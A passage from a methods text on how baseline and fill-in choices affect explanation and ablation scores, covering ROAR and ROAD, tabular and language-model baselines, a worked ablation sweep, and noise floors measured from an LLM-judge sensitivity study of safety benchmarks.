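With the average colour, SmoothGrad ranked worst under one order of deletion and best under the other. The two orders agreed when the new fill-in was used, and their rank correlation across all eight methods in the study rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Retraining also made little difference to the ranking once the holes were less obvious, so ROAD skips it. ROAD took 33 seconds to score one method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

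The new ranking nearly reverses ROAR's, where SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were far ahead of plain SmoothGrad. The different datasets may be part of the reason, but on CIFAR-10 changing only the fill-in moved SmoothGrad from last to first. It is a good sign when two orders of deletion give the same ranking, but a consistent test can still rank the wrong methods highest.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; presented at a workshop in 2026) found that ROAR and ROAD can both give a better score to an explanation map that contains no more information about the network. Blurring a map uses only the map itself, so it can't add such information. Yet blurring the maps before scoring them lowered accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD.

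This does not prove that the scores are wrong, because smoothing a noisy measurement can bring it closer to the truth without adding information. Another of their tests provides stronger evidence. On photographs of birds, deleting a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71.0% accuracy, and deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%. Neither choice depends on the network, so a method that marks solid patches has an advantage over one that marks scattered pixels, whatever the network uses. Song and colleagues still consider ROAR and ROAD useful but advise against ranking methods by these scores alone.

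### Changing one baseline at a time

Removal experiments have two baselines, one in the explanation and one in the score, and a researcher has to say which one changed. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) changed the one in the explanation in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. They tried six baselines with four explanation methods on five tabular datasets, including spam emails and credit card transactions. To compute the score, they always replaced the top-ranked features with random noise.

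No baseline did best in every case. Average records, constants, blurred records and small random changes to the record often did well, while uniform noise and the most distant record often failed to beat a random control. The success of constants doesn't show that zero is a good baseline in general, because the researchers had standardised the continuous features, which made zero their average. They also can't tell whether another fill-in would have produced the same winners. Testing every explanation baseline with every fill-in would answer that. If one baseline did best with all of them, its success couldn't be due to a match with the fill-in used for scoring.

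*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) objects to scoring explanations with unfamiliar inputs. A model has not learned how to respond to such inputs, so its response depends on accidents such as the random numbers used to start its training, while people who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned. The paper rejects the usual complaint that an unfamiliar input makes the cause of a fall in confidence unclear. If a researcher replaces a word and the model's confidence falls, the replacement caused the fall.

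One study compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Blocking attention to a word or replacing it with the mask token reduced accuracy least. In one test, replacing words with vectors of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did. The researchers then trained new models on ordinary texts together with copies that had most of their words removed. For these models, the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared, while accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average.

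Training on such copies also changed the ranking of explanation methods. One score measures how much confidence a model loses when only the top-ranked words remain, so lower is better. On an entailment test, Anchors scored 11.9 and LIME 20.0 with ordinary models, but with the retrained models LIME scored 27.1 and Anchors 31.0. Hase and colleagues' search method came first with both. The order of LIME and Anchors therefore depends on how the models respond to unfamiliar text, but the search method's lead does not.

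### Running a sweep

Since no score is free of a baseline, the practical alternative is to run the experiment with several baselines and see which conclusions hold.

1. State the question as a contrast, such as "What does this component add once the model expects a name?"
2. List the baselines that fit the question, and write down why the others don't, before seeing any results.
3. Run all of them with the same model, inputs and measure. Check what the model does on each baseline by itself.
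4. Report every change of sign or rank, along with the individual results.

Suppose a researcher measures the importance of three components of a language model with three kinds of ablation.

| Replacement | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9 | 5 | 4 | A, B, C |
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 1 | B, A, C |
| Resample | 4 | 5 | 2 | B, A, C |

"C matters least" holds for all three replacements, but "A matters most" holds only for zero ablation. Some statements about size also hold for all three, such as "A matters at least twice as much as C".

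The researcher should then use the original question to decide which component is most important. It is B if the question is what each component passes on about the particular prompt, but A if an engineer wants to delete a component without replacing it. The gap between A's scores of 9 and 2 suggests that A resembles the massive activations, which matter mainly for their usual value.

None of the attributions in this example change sign, but attributions often do, as when the climate network's credits turned negative against a warmer baseline. Morasso and colleagues note that researchers commonly keep only the absolute values of attributions. A feature with a credit of +3 against one baseline and −3 against another would then look unchanged.

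### The noise floor

Changing the baseline nearly always changes the numbers a little, but so do changes that should not matter, such as rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. Researchers can measure how much rewording moves the result and treat that as the noise floor. If a new baseline moves the result no further than rewording does, the change can't be attributed to the baseline.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports figures from safety tests in which one language model judges another's answers. Six models answered 400 harmful requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each answer under 12 prompts, with three wordings for each of four prompt types. Some prompts told the judge to check an answer claim by claim, others told it to judge the answer as a whole, and some introduced the judge as an expert.

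| Model | Range of harmful-response rates over all 12 prompts | Largest range from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.2 points | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Average | 13.4 | 10.8 |

Comparing averages is a better way to measure the effect of prompt type than subtracting 10.8 from 13.4 and attributing the remaining 2.6 points to it. A range over 12 prompts can't be smaller than a range over three of them, and ranges tend to grow as prompts are added. The average harmful rate was 13.6% when the judge considered an answer as a whole and 10.7% when it checked the answer claim by claim. This 2.9-point difference is much smaller than the difference a change of wording can make. The effect was also reversed for MiniMax M2, whose rate fell from about 3% to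 less than 0.5% when the judge considered answers as a whole.

The floor differs from model to model. A shift of 8 points in the harmful-response rate would be unremarkable for DeepSeek V3 but nearly four times the floor for GPT-4.1. As in the example with three components, some conclusions held throughout, with DeepSeek V3 having the highest rate and MiniMax M2 the lowest under every prompt, while models in the middle changed places. Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was the most accurate, so the study measures disagreement rather than error.

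These figures can also make the floor seem too high. A baseline effect is a difference between two conditions, and if the researcher uses the same judge prompt for both, much of the effect of its wording cancels. Suppose a blank image raises a model's harmful-response rate as follows:

| Judge's wording | Text only | With blank image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
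| Second | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| Third | 30% | 35% | 5 points |

Rewording moves each rate by 20 points or more, but the difference hardly changes. The fair comparison is between the baseline effect and the amount by which rewording moves that effect, which here is only one point. A researcher who compared 4 points with 20 would dismiss a real result. The same care is needed when the wording under test belongs to the baseline itself. If adding a system message changes refusals by 3 points, but three versions of that message differ from one another by 5, the result says little about system messages in general. (For refusals, it is best to repeat this check separately for the threshold and for discrimination.)

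Ablation scores are also noisy, and a researcher can measure the noise by repeating the experiment with a new sample of prompts, new random replacements or another sentence template. If this changes the scores under mean ablation by 1.5, B's lead of 1 over A is not established.

### What a sweep can miss

Every added baseline requires another full run, and five baselines with ten wordings each require 50 runs. For ROAR, the extra compute is prohibitive. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets and trained five networks for each combination, for a total of 1,350 networks with a single fill-in. Running the sweep on a subset takes less compute but is less precise. With accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2 points for 500 questions and about 7 for 50.

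Agreement among baselines proves little if they share a fault. *Back to the Baseline* also studied a test called insertion, which starts from a picture made entirely of the baseline and restores the top-ranked pixels. Over 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations, the ranking of methods was much more stable than with deletion. But 80% of the methods' insertion score came from pictures very unlike the training data. All 11 starting pictures were unlike the training data, so a method did well if it quickly restored a picture that resembled it.

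None of the baselines in that study both removed the information and kept the image close to the training data, so a sweep over standard image baselines may not include a good one. The paper proposes a new baseline, an image designed to leave the network's second-to-last layer at zero. This improves the trade-off between the two goals, but every network needs its own image, so scores for two networks no longer use the same baseline.

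Baselines may also agree for mathematical reasons. With squared error, random draws always produce twice as much error as the mean, as they did for the unit with the values 4, 5 and 6. Resample and mean ablation therefore always rank components the same way, so their agreement is only one piece of evidence. The scores of A and C in the sweep fit this pattern exactly, and B's nearly do.

Averaging scores over several baselines produces a single number but hides how much the scores depend on the baseline. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which presents a new explanation method for images, averages all the scores in its main comparison over black, average-colour and blurred fill-ins. This prevents any one fill-in from deciding the result, but a method that scores 0.4 with all three gets the same average as one that scores 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) instead uses two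 ways of removing pixels and measures how the scores differ between them.

Averaging the scores can restore a conclusion that the sweep had overturned. Across the three kinds of ablation, component A averages 5.0, B averages 4.3 and C averages 2.3. A comes first again, although B beat it under two of the three, because zero ablation produces the largest scores and so has the most influence on the average. Averaging the ranks instead puts B first.
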